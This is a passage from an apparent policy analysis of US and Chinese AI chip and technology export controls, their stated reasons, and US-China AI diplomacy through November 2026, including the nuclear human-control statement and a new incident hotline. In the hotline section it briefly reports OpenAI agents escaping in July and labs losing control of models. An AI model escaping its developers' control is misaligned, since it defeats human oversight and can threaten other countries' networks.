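The controls also apply to companies outside the United States. BIS can require a licence for a foreign product if its maker used American technology. Such rules have effectively stopped ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan from selling their advanced chip-making machines to Chinese customers, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. BIS also keeps a list of companies that need special permission to buy goods covered by its rules. In October 2023 it added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, and required factories to obtain a licence before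 sending them advanced chips, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

In theory, a Chinese company cannot avoid the rules by opening a branch abroad. In May 2026, amid questions about whether Chinese AI companies were getting chips through countries like Malaysia, BIS reminded exporters that the licence requirement depends on where the buyer is headquartered. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that this had been the rule since 2023.

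### The controls beside the pledges

| Date | Control | Effect | Nearest pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | US restricts sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China | Tighter | A year before the first summit |
| 17 October 2023 | US closes gaps and covers more countries | Tighter | China's Global AI Governance Initiative the next day; Bletchley two weeks later |
| 21 December 2023 | China shortens its list of controlled technologies but bans exports of rare-earth magnet technology | Mixed | Seven weeks after Bletchley |
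| 2–3 December 2024 | US restricts fast memory chips and lists 140 more entities; China bans sales of gallium and germanium to the US | Tighter | Five months after China's UN resolution |
| 13 January 2025 | US issues the AI diffusion rule, requiring licences worldwide | Tighter | Four weeks before Paris |
| April–July 2025 | US stops H20 sales, drops the diffusion rule, then allows the H20 again | Mixed | Between the Paris summit and China's global action plan |
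| 29 September–9 October 2025 | US extends its company list to subsidiaries; China extends its rare-earth controls abroad | Tighter, until a truce | Days after the launch of the UN Dialogue |
| 8 December 2025–15 January 2026 | US allows H200 sales under conditions | Looser | Five weeks before New Delhi |
| 16 October 2026 | China proposes controls on 23 AI technologies | Tighter | Three months after the treaty for its World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) |
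| 19 November 2026 | US restricts remote access and sales to five more countries | Tighter | Nine months after New Delhi |

In October 2023, BIS tightened its 2022 rule to correct what it saw as weaknesses, after a year of working through public comments. The timing was therefore probably not a deliberate snub to Bletchley, though it looks almost like one. Still, the administration did not delay the rule because of the coming summit or the prospect of signing a declaration with China.

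The records of Biden and Trump suggest that signing pledges does not make a government more generous with its technology, though two presidents are a tiny sample. Biden's officials signed at Bletchley and in Seoul and led a UN resolution on AI, yet they repeatedly tightened the export controls. Trump's officials made the largest concession on chips, even though they had refused to sign in Paris and voted against the UN's scientific panel. They did endorse the New Delhi text, but they had announced the concession two months before that summit.

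Congress has mostly pushed for tighter controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend export law to cover remote access to chips, and a House committee approved another that would let Congress block chip sales to China.

### Why Washington tightened and eased

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said its October 2023 rule was meant to keep China from obtaining technology for modern weapons and surveillance. It described its approach as "calibrated" and focused on the most advanced technologies. But it also pointed out that, under the law behind the controls, American security requires American leadership in science and technology, so the aim was broader than keeping chips from the Chinese army.

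The diffusion rule of January 2025 came closest to the language of universal benefit. According to a summary by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving countries and companies that accepted security conditions access to the most advanced models and large chip clusters. The rule also controlled the weights of the most powerful closed AI models, but it exempted models that anyone could download because officials judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of open publication outweighed the risks. This reasoning resembles a pledge, though it does not refer to one.

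Trade bargaining explains much of what happened to the export controls in 2025. In April the Trump administration told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell even the H20 to China, and Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion. In July officials allowed sales again. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said this was part of a trade deal in which China would resume selling rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales to China.

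The H200 decision also openly involved money. When Trump announced it in December 2025, he said that the United States would receive 25% and that the policy would support American jobs. The new export rule took effect a month later, alongside a tariff that used the same chip performance thresholds, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule requires an American laboratory to test each shipment, so chips from Taiwan must enter the United States on their way to China and can incur the tariff.

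In its own explanation, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS cited the need to maintain America's "technological superiority" and the security benefits of leading in AI. It did not mention revenue. BIS now considers chips case by case if they score up to 21,000, more than four times the old limit, and meet a limit on memory speed. The seller must show that exports to China will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from products for American users. Its shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers.

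Bureau of Industry and Security officials say the conditions are partly meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". The licensing rule is a dominance strategy, because it lets China have better chips only if Americans have more of them and get them first.

American officials did not cite a benefit-for-all pledge as a reason for any of these changes. They cited security in nearly every explanation, while trade and revenue account for much of the easing of the controls.

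### China's controls

Beijing has also used export controls, mostly on minerals, where it is strongest. Seven weeks after Bletchley, it cut its catalogue of controlled technologies from 164 items to 134, according to the law firm Covington (2023). But the revised list banned exports of technology for making rare-earth magnets, which motors, missiles and data storage need.

On 9 October 2025 China's commerce ministry announced much wider controls on rare earths, battery materials and the equipment to process them. For some goods, it claimed the power to license sales between two foreign countries if the product contained Chinese materials or relied on Chinese technology. Chinese materials making up as little as 0.1% of the value of some products were enough to trigger the rule. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) compares the terms with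 America's rules on foreign-made goods. The ministry also planned to decide case by case whether to license rare earths for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses.

The ministry gave two reasons: Chinese materials were reaching foreign armed forces through third parties, and the United States had just expanded its own controls. Ten days earlier, BIS had extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on its lists. The trade scholar Cui describes this sequence in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. Retaliation therefore explains a large part of the ministry's decision, though rules this detailed must have taken more than ten days to prepare.

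The ministry also said that the controls would protect world peace, and it exempted shipments for medical emergencies and disaster relief. Like America's exemption for open models, this one covered a use that helps everyone, but it would have done little for a European carmaker. Some European car-parts factories had already stopped production that spring because an earlier round of Chinese controls had left them without magnets.

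Trump and Xi met in South Korea three weeks later, and each side suspended its new measures for a year. By May 2026 they had not agreed to extend the truce, as Paul Triolo noted in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. The truce shows that the two governments could ease their controls by trading concessions, without either needing to believe that the other cared about humanity.

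### Now the models themselves

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on AI technologies. The draft would add 40 technologies to its export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. It would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, central government functions or vital infrastructure. It would also restrict exports of some AI chip designs, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

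The ministry wanted to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and alters malicious software by itself, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and it exempted anything already public through open releases or academic papers. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites and apps. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement, pending final rules.

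Within a week, DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). So the system has not closed off China's open models so far. But Beijing chose to oversee transfers that would let a foreign user run a model independently, and not online services that a Chinese company can switch off. That distinction is hard to reconcile with its description of AI as a public good. Reuters had reported in July that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

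Chinese officials described the draft as routine and not aimed at any country. In China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), officials and experts spoke of both protecting core technology and committing to "high-level openness". An unnamed solar executive told Global Times that the catalogue "upholds a globally inclusive and shared landscape", although it lists things that China will not share. One executive does not speak for the ministry, but we would expect this kind of defence if universal language had become a tool.

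The United States also held back foreign access to Anthropic's latest models in the middle of 2026. Cameron Kerry called this an "embargo" in an essay listed by Tanner and colleagues, but the word leaves unclear which models the government withheld, whether allies lost access as well as Chinese users, and how long the hold lasted. Those details matter because a short delay while the government checked a model's hacking abilities could protect everyone, whereas a long ban on use by foreign hospitals and companies would conflict with "benefits for all" about as clearly as any government action could.

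Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wrote in DigiChina's collection that Anthropic itself was cautious with Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and released it to only a limited group. Chinese officials first suspected American hype, or a pretext for keeping Chinese users out. They later grew more worried that American firms could develop such tools and leave Chinese networks exposed.

### Can a narrow control be good for everyone?

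The United States argues that the controls are compatible with the pledges because a farmer or a clinic can use AI without owning thousands of the best chips, while an army developing weapons may need them. If the controls stop only dangerous buyers, most people keep the benefits of AI and everyone is safer. In November 2026 the bureau repeated both parts of this argument in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), promising to promote "the global adoption of American technology" and to protect sensitive technology from misuse.

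The argument works best for particular buyers, such as a weapons laboratory. It works less well for a whole country, because far more people in China could benefit from AI as patients than would use it to design missiles. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises companies on these rules, describes the controls as part of an effort to limit Chinese companies' access to computing power for frontier AI, for "military and civilian purposes". The conditions on the H200 also protect America's lead and its customers' priority in getting chips, neither of which has much to do with weapons.

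China accuses the United States of using security as an excuse. In November 2026, Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) quoted Chinese experts as saying that American officials were stretching the definition of national security. When the diffusion rule came out, China's commerce ministry warned that the rule would severely damage the interests of companies worldwide, including American ones, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025). China's Global AI Governance Initiative had already condemned such barriers in general terms.

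This argument is partly convincing. A country that calls for AI "for the good of all" should explain why it limits how many chips a fifth of humanity can buy. But the United States never promised to supply chips. The UN resolutions support technology transfer only on terms that both sides accept, and most of the texts exclude military AI, which is the main stated reason for the controls. The pledges are too vague for either the controls or their repeal to break them.

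China also weakens its own charge, because it copied the reach of its rare-earth rules from the American rules it condemns. Cui, who defended the October 2026 draft in Global Times, argued that many countries manage technology exports and that China needed to stop others from "cherry-picking" its best work. American officials could use the same argument to defend their chip controls.

Beijing itself has kept American chips out of China. In 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it. After Washington approved the H200, Beijing delayed purchases and was still holding up the deal in May 2026. Lee described an internal debate between officials who wanted the computing power and officials who feared dependence on American technology. If Beijing believed its people were being unfairly deprived of chips, it might have let them buy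 the chips when they could, though it also had reason to doubt how long the offer would last.

Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips to China in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Meanwhile, the American treasury secretary was asking who at Nvidia had known about possible breaches of the export rules.

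### Countries caught in between

Third countries have complained mostly about being treated as suspects. The diffusion rule required a US licence to export advanced chips to any country, though the terms were easier for some (Caixin Global, 2025). Eighteen close allies, including ten members of the European Union, got the best terms. The other 17 EU members, including Poland, faced limits. The European Commission objected on the day the rule came out, saying that selling chips to all of Europe was in America's interest.

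In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allies. The protests seem to have had some effect, although the new administration also had its own reasons for disliking the rule. The Europeans and the companies appealed mainly to American interests and their own. They also had bargaining power as customers and allies.

The November 2026 rule formally abolished most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights, but revived some of the same grievances. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks chips sold there may end up in China. American companies operating in those countries are largely exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian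 company can.

Data centres anywhere in the world may also need a licence if they provide Chinese companies with computing power above a combined score of 12 million, or roughly 760 H200 chips. Existing data centres above this threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

Singapore's government said it was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). The rule covers Singapore even though it belongs to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. The rule is unlikely to be punishment for joining China's WAICO. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil had signed the WAICO treaty in July, but BIS gave smuggling as its reason, and the rule also covers Singapore and Thailand.

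The exemption for American companies fits the idea that Washington wants to spread AI through its own suppliers. The rule requires licences rather than banning exports, and many applicants may succeed. But the UN resolutions ask rich countries to help poorer ones build their own capacity, and this rule makes it harder for four middle-income countries to get capacity except by renting it from American companies.

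### What happened to Chinese computing

The controls appear to have slowed Chinese AI developers and sped up Chinese chipmaking. Chan reported that Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023. By 2025 Chinese-made chips made up nearly 41% of that market, about half of them from Huawei. He expected Huawei to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and another Chinese company, Cambricon, planned to deliver 500,000.

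These figures are less impressive than they look. A domestic chipmaker's share will rise if a foreign government forbids its main competitor to sell, even if customers end up with less computing power than they wanted. Individually, Chinese chips remain well behind Nvidia's best, so Huawei links many of them into systems that use more electricity for the same work.

The ban on equipment may matter more than the ban on chips. Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so they make several passes with older ones to etch the same fine patterns. This ruins more chips and raises the cost of each one that works. According to Chan, manufacturing capacity is China's main near-term bottleneck. Factories linked to the effort aim to increase advanced production fivefold within one to two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the machine that ASML is barred from selling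 to China, but commercial use is probably years away.

Developers have also adapted by designing models that need less computing power, training models on the outputs of American ones, renting chips abroad and, in some cases, using smuggled chips. Chan concluded that the controls had slowed China's AI in the near term but might speed up its chip industry in the longer term. That seems fair, although the longer-term effect is harder to establish, because China had set out to lead in chips as early as 2014 and some of the growth would have come anyway. But Chan thought that two waves of American restrictions, first on Huawei under Trump and then on AI chips under Biden, had persuaded Chinese leaders to make self-sufficiency a priority.

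If he is right, the controls have also made a later agreement harder. Governments could verify a limit on computing power most easily if a few foreign companies sold nearly all the advanced chips. As China makes more of its own chips, inspectors would depend less on Nvidia's sales records and more on access to Chinese factories.

### What this test cannot settle

The official reasons for the controls don't mention the pledges, but this is limited evidence that the pledges had no influence. American law lets BIS restrict exports for reasons of security and foreign policy, so its lawyers will cite those reasons whatever else officials discussed. Chinese ministries work under similar laws. If an official had argued for an exemption because of what the government signed at Bletchley, the published rule would probably not mention it.

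When universal benefit and national advantage conflicted, both governments usually chose national advantage. They made exceptions mainly in exchange for money or a trade concession, or for uses that required them to give up little. The pledges may still have had some effect. Without them, the United States might have controlled open models or cut off more countries, and China might have made its rare-earth rules harsher. Officials may even have dropped a planned control because of a pledge, but governments tend to keep such discussions secret for decades.

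## Have Washington and Beijing agreed on any restraint in AI?

Any calming effect of the pledges on the rivalry is more likely to show in agreements between the two governments than in export controls, which each imposes on its own. Since November 2023, American and Chinese leaders have discussed AI at summits under two US presidents. They have agreed that people, not machines, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and that each country should be able to warn the other about serious AI incidents. An American official says they have also agreed to keep people involved in other military decisions. They have not agreed to build less AI or build it more slowly.

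### One day in Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping arranged the first talks between their governments on AI when they met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Two weeks earlier, both countries had accepted the same list of dangers by signing the Bletchley Declaration, and the US commerce secretary and China's vice minister of science had shared a stage at the Bletchley summit. The timing suggests that Bletchley helped, but the leaders might well have arranged the talks without it. Officials had been preparing the Woodside meeting for months, as part of a wider effort to repair relations after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon that February. The leaders also restored contact between their armed forces and agreed to cooperate against fentanyl.

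American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva for one day of talks on AI, on 14 May 2024. American officials had told reporters that they would not negotiate over technology controls, and on the day of the talks Biden raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars and chips. The White House said afterwards that its delegation had stressed "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and raised concerns about Chinese misuse of the technology. China's foreign ministry said that its side had objected to American restrictions and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

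Both delegations drew on universal wording here, but each picked the parts that suited it, and the shared language did not lead to an agreement. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" comes from the title of the American-led UN resolution that China had co-sponsored two months earlier.

### A sentence about nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese government's summary included the same point.

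The White House account also contains the clearest link between a US-China agreement and an earlier universal text. Its passage on AI first notes that the two countries had co-sponsored each other's General Assembly resolutions, so at least one government thought them worth citing as a foundation. It then reports that the leaders wanted to reduce the risks of AI and promote "AI for good for all", which is almost the wording of China's resolution.

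The nuclear sentence probably has a different origin. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly asked China and Russia to match it. Washington was therefore asking Beijing to accept existing American policy. Neither government gave up anything it is known to have wanted, since a leader has little reason to let a machine start a nuclear war. The 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit was similar, because neither superpower had much use for them there.

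The agreement also covers only the final decision to launch, which it reserves for people. It does not limit the use of AI in the systems that inform that decision. If an AI misread satellite data and reported an incoming attack, a president with ten minutes to respond could order a disastrous launch without breaking the agreement. The leaders did not arrange any way to check each other's command systems. Still, China had not joined the Western commitment before, and a later Chinese leader who wanted to automate a launch would have to go back on Xi's word.

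### AI joins the trade talks

Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a dialogue on AI. China's commerce ministry said the two countries had set it up within their existing trade talks, under Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The trade teams held the first AI exchange while meeting in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the exchange on 24 September, during Xi's state visit to Washington.

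AI is the seventh item in the ministry's ten-point account of the talks, after financial services and before the extension of a tariff truce. The list also covers coal, farm goods and direct flights. The two sides also planned to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of imports from each other. No official has described the AI dialogue as a concession in exchange for any of this, and it would have required little of either side. But the trade talks provided the people and meetings for arranging it, and a reason to end a summit with good news.

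One advantage of this setting is that the trade teams had met eight times since the previous year, whereas the Geneva delegations never met again. Bessent and He also both report to leaders who care about the results. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the new working-level contacts could make relations more stable, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The drawback is that a quarrel over tariffs could now stop the AI talks too. China has suspended safety talks over unrelated disputes before. In July 2024, it halted nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

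At the end of the state visit, both governments published what they had agreed. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House version, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) also quotes the English text from China's State Council.

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
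| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on its "establishment" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The versions are so similar that negotiators must have settled the wording together. They took less care with the wording on Iran. The White House reported an agreement that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, while the Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), says Iran should keep its own promise not to develop one.

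The two versions differ most visibly in what they call the technology. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", but Chinese officials went on calling it AI. Trump uses his term for AI in general, so the two versions probably cover the same technology.

Neither version mentions Bletchley, the UN resolutions or humanity. The summit declarations also pair risks with benefits, but almost anyone would describe a new technology that way.

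### A hotline without a list of emergencies

The incident channel is the most practical thing the two governments have agreed on. Bessent made it his priority in the meetings before the summit, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Some people compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", actually a teleprinter link, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous.

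The escape of OpenAI's agents in July had given both governments a reason to want something similar. An agent that escapes from an American laboratory could just as easily get into a Chinese network, and officials there might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A quick warning could prevent a dangerous response. It would also help the country that sends it, so the channel needs little goodwill to work.

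However, as Berkowitz noted, the governments have not explained what counts as an incident or what a warning must include. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that they also had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

These details matter because a government will sometimes prefer to stay silent. Warning a rival reveals that a laboratory has lost control of a model, and perhaps what the model can do. Hiding the accident could still be worse than reporting it if the model has already reached the rival's computers, because the rival may find out anyway. But little stops a country from keeping quiet about an accident that stays within its borders. A channel also works only if the other side answers. After the balloon incident in February 2023, China declined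 the Pentagon's request for a call with the Chinese defence minister.

The channel is close to the small first step recommended in game theory, since each side can learn whether the other is honest without risking much. But it doesn't restrain either side, because a country could report every accident promptly and still build AI as fast as it liked. Trump seemed to prefer this. When he agreed to the alert system, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

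### Did the dialogue meet again in November?

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He said they should have "no illusions" about their differences. In the published reports of the speech, he appealed to shared risks and the danger of misunderstanding, but not to any summit declaration or UN text. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue came with no commitment to slow AI development.

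Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and AI came up. This may have been the promised second round. The Korea Times wrote in September that the "next exchange" probably meant the leaders' own meeting, in which case it happened on time. But the commerce ministry had described a dialogue led by Bessent and He, with another round due by the end of November, and neither government appears to have announced one. The officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, but they have not published any results.

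*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) carries the official Chinese summary. In it, Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks so that AI "always remains under human control", and Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and what he called "super intelligence". The summary does not mention a session of the dialogue, a list of incidents or a working hotline. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but BigGo is an aggregator, and the phrase is not in the Chinese summary.

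The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip.

If the leaders did agree on this, it goes well beyond the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons. But Bessent described the agreement in two ways in the same interview. He said both that people must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI must not act alone in "major" military actions. The first version would rule out a missile defence system that fires automatically because a sailor would react too slowly. The second could allow that system and many autonomous drones, depending on what counts as major.

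The Chinese summary does not mention a military agreement. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with one, but he has made similar remarks about AI in general. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. For now, the evidence for this agreement is weaker than for the Lima statement, which both governments put in writing.

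Bessent said the agreement would not affect the competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the improvement in relations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will need to address the tariff truce first.

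### The companies ask for a slowdown

In September 2026, heads of AI companies called for slower AI development, which neither Washington nor Beijing had proposed. Dario Amodei's version required democracies to keep their lead over China.

This condition limits how long a slowdown could delay American progress. Suppose the American lead is eight months, as the US government's testing centre estimated in April. If American developers worked at half speed and Chinese ones did not slow down, the lead would be gone in 16 months. By then the Americans would have made eight months' worth of progress, so the slowdown would have delayed them by eight months, or less if they wanted to keep some of the lead. The delay might be longer in practice, because some Chinese developers learn from American models and would slow down too. A delay beyond that would need China's agreement.

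China has little reason to agree to a slowdown designed to keep it behind. Its foreign ministry responded in the language of universal benefit, calling for AI "for good and for all", and Trump responded by pointing to the American lead. Each government used the other as a reason not to slow down.

At the end of the month, the American companies signed Trump's Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers audits and controls but doesn't limit how fast they may build. A company that slowed down alone would lose ground to the others. An agreement among all the American laboratories could prevent that, but it might need the government to protect it from competition law, and Trump has shown no interest in a slowdown.

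*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi used his visit to say that it must develop under human control. In the game theorists' terms, a leader who doubts the danger will put a higher value on winning alone, which makes Trump harder to persuade than Xi if both mean what they say. But Xi leads the country that is behind, and he has more to gain from rules that apply to the one ahead.

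### Military AI in larger rooms

Both countries have been more cautious about endorsing commitments on military AI when other governments wrote the text. The Netherlands held the first summit on responsible AI in the military domain in The Hague in February 2023, and the United States and China both endorsed its general call for responsible use. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action". At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing text, and neither the United States nor China did.

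Two weeks after refusing a military pledge at A Coruña, the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, a universal pledge. Neither text was binding, but the two governments seem to think that a pledge about weapons might one day limit what their armed forces can do, while one about sharing AI's benefits probably won't limit anything.

Governments have spent 13 years in Geneva negotiating over autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human action. The talks take place under a UN convention on conventional arms. On 21 November 2026, two days after the Shenzhen meeting, the convention's member governments agreed to start drafting international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text, and that governments have not decided whether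 it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year process ending in a non-binding agreement.

The convention's members decide by consensus, so both the United States and China accepted this. They may still want different rules. China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its 2022 paper counts a weapon as unacceptable only if, among other things, it is impossible to switch off. Few armies would want such a weapon. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not always mean that a person approves each attack. Neither position rules out the drones that the two countries are building.

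If Trump and Xi did agree in Shenzhen that people must be involved in every military decision, their negotiators could propose that wording in Geneva. It would go further than either country's stated policy, and whether the negotiators propose it should show how serious the leaders were.

### Did the declarations help?

People who value the declarations can argue that they gave the two governments contacts and a common vocabulary. Bletchley came just before Woodside, and in Lima the White House cited the UN resolutions. The summits also helped make the loss of human control a normal subject for diplomats. Officials who have already signed a statement about catastrophic harm don't need to begin a meeting by arguing about whether the danger is real. Scientists from both countries worked on the same problem in private, beginning with a meeting at Ditchley Park in England a few weeks before Bletchley.

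The other explanation is that each government agreed only to what was already in its interest. Neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war, and each would like to hear about the other's accidents. The order of events supports this explanation. Biden's administration endorsed the summit declarations and led a UN resolution, but its diplomacy with Beijing produced only one day of talks and one sentence about nuclear weapons. Trump's administration voted against the UN's scientific panel and rejects global governance of AI, yet it set up a dialogue with named leaders and an incident channel. If the declarations had been necessary for agreement, we would expect Biden's administration to have achieved more with Beijing than Trump's.

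This comparison is not quite fair to Biden. By 2026 AI systems had broken into real companies' networks, so Trump faced a more obvious problem and a Chinese leader who was more worried about it. Trump also inherited the earlier contacts. But the greater danger also supports the explanation from self-interest, since it was the biggest change.

The vocabulary may still have made agreement easier. Bessent's remark about human judgment being in command was much like the language on human control at all times in China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. The resemblance could be a coincidence, because American officers talked about keeping a "human in the loop" long before any AI summit. Nobody involved in the 2026 talks has publicly credited an earlier declaration, but negotiators rarely explain the sources of their wording.

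Almost everything the two governments have agreed on so far concerns AI's dangers. They have said they will discuss AI's benefits, but neither has offered the other a share of them, and the promise to share was the part of the pledges meant to make coming second less frightening. If the declarations did help these talks, Bletchley's warning about catastrophic harm probably helped more than its phrase about the good of all.
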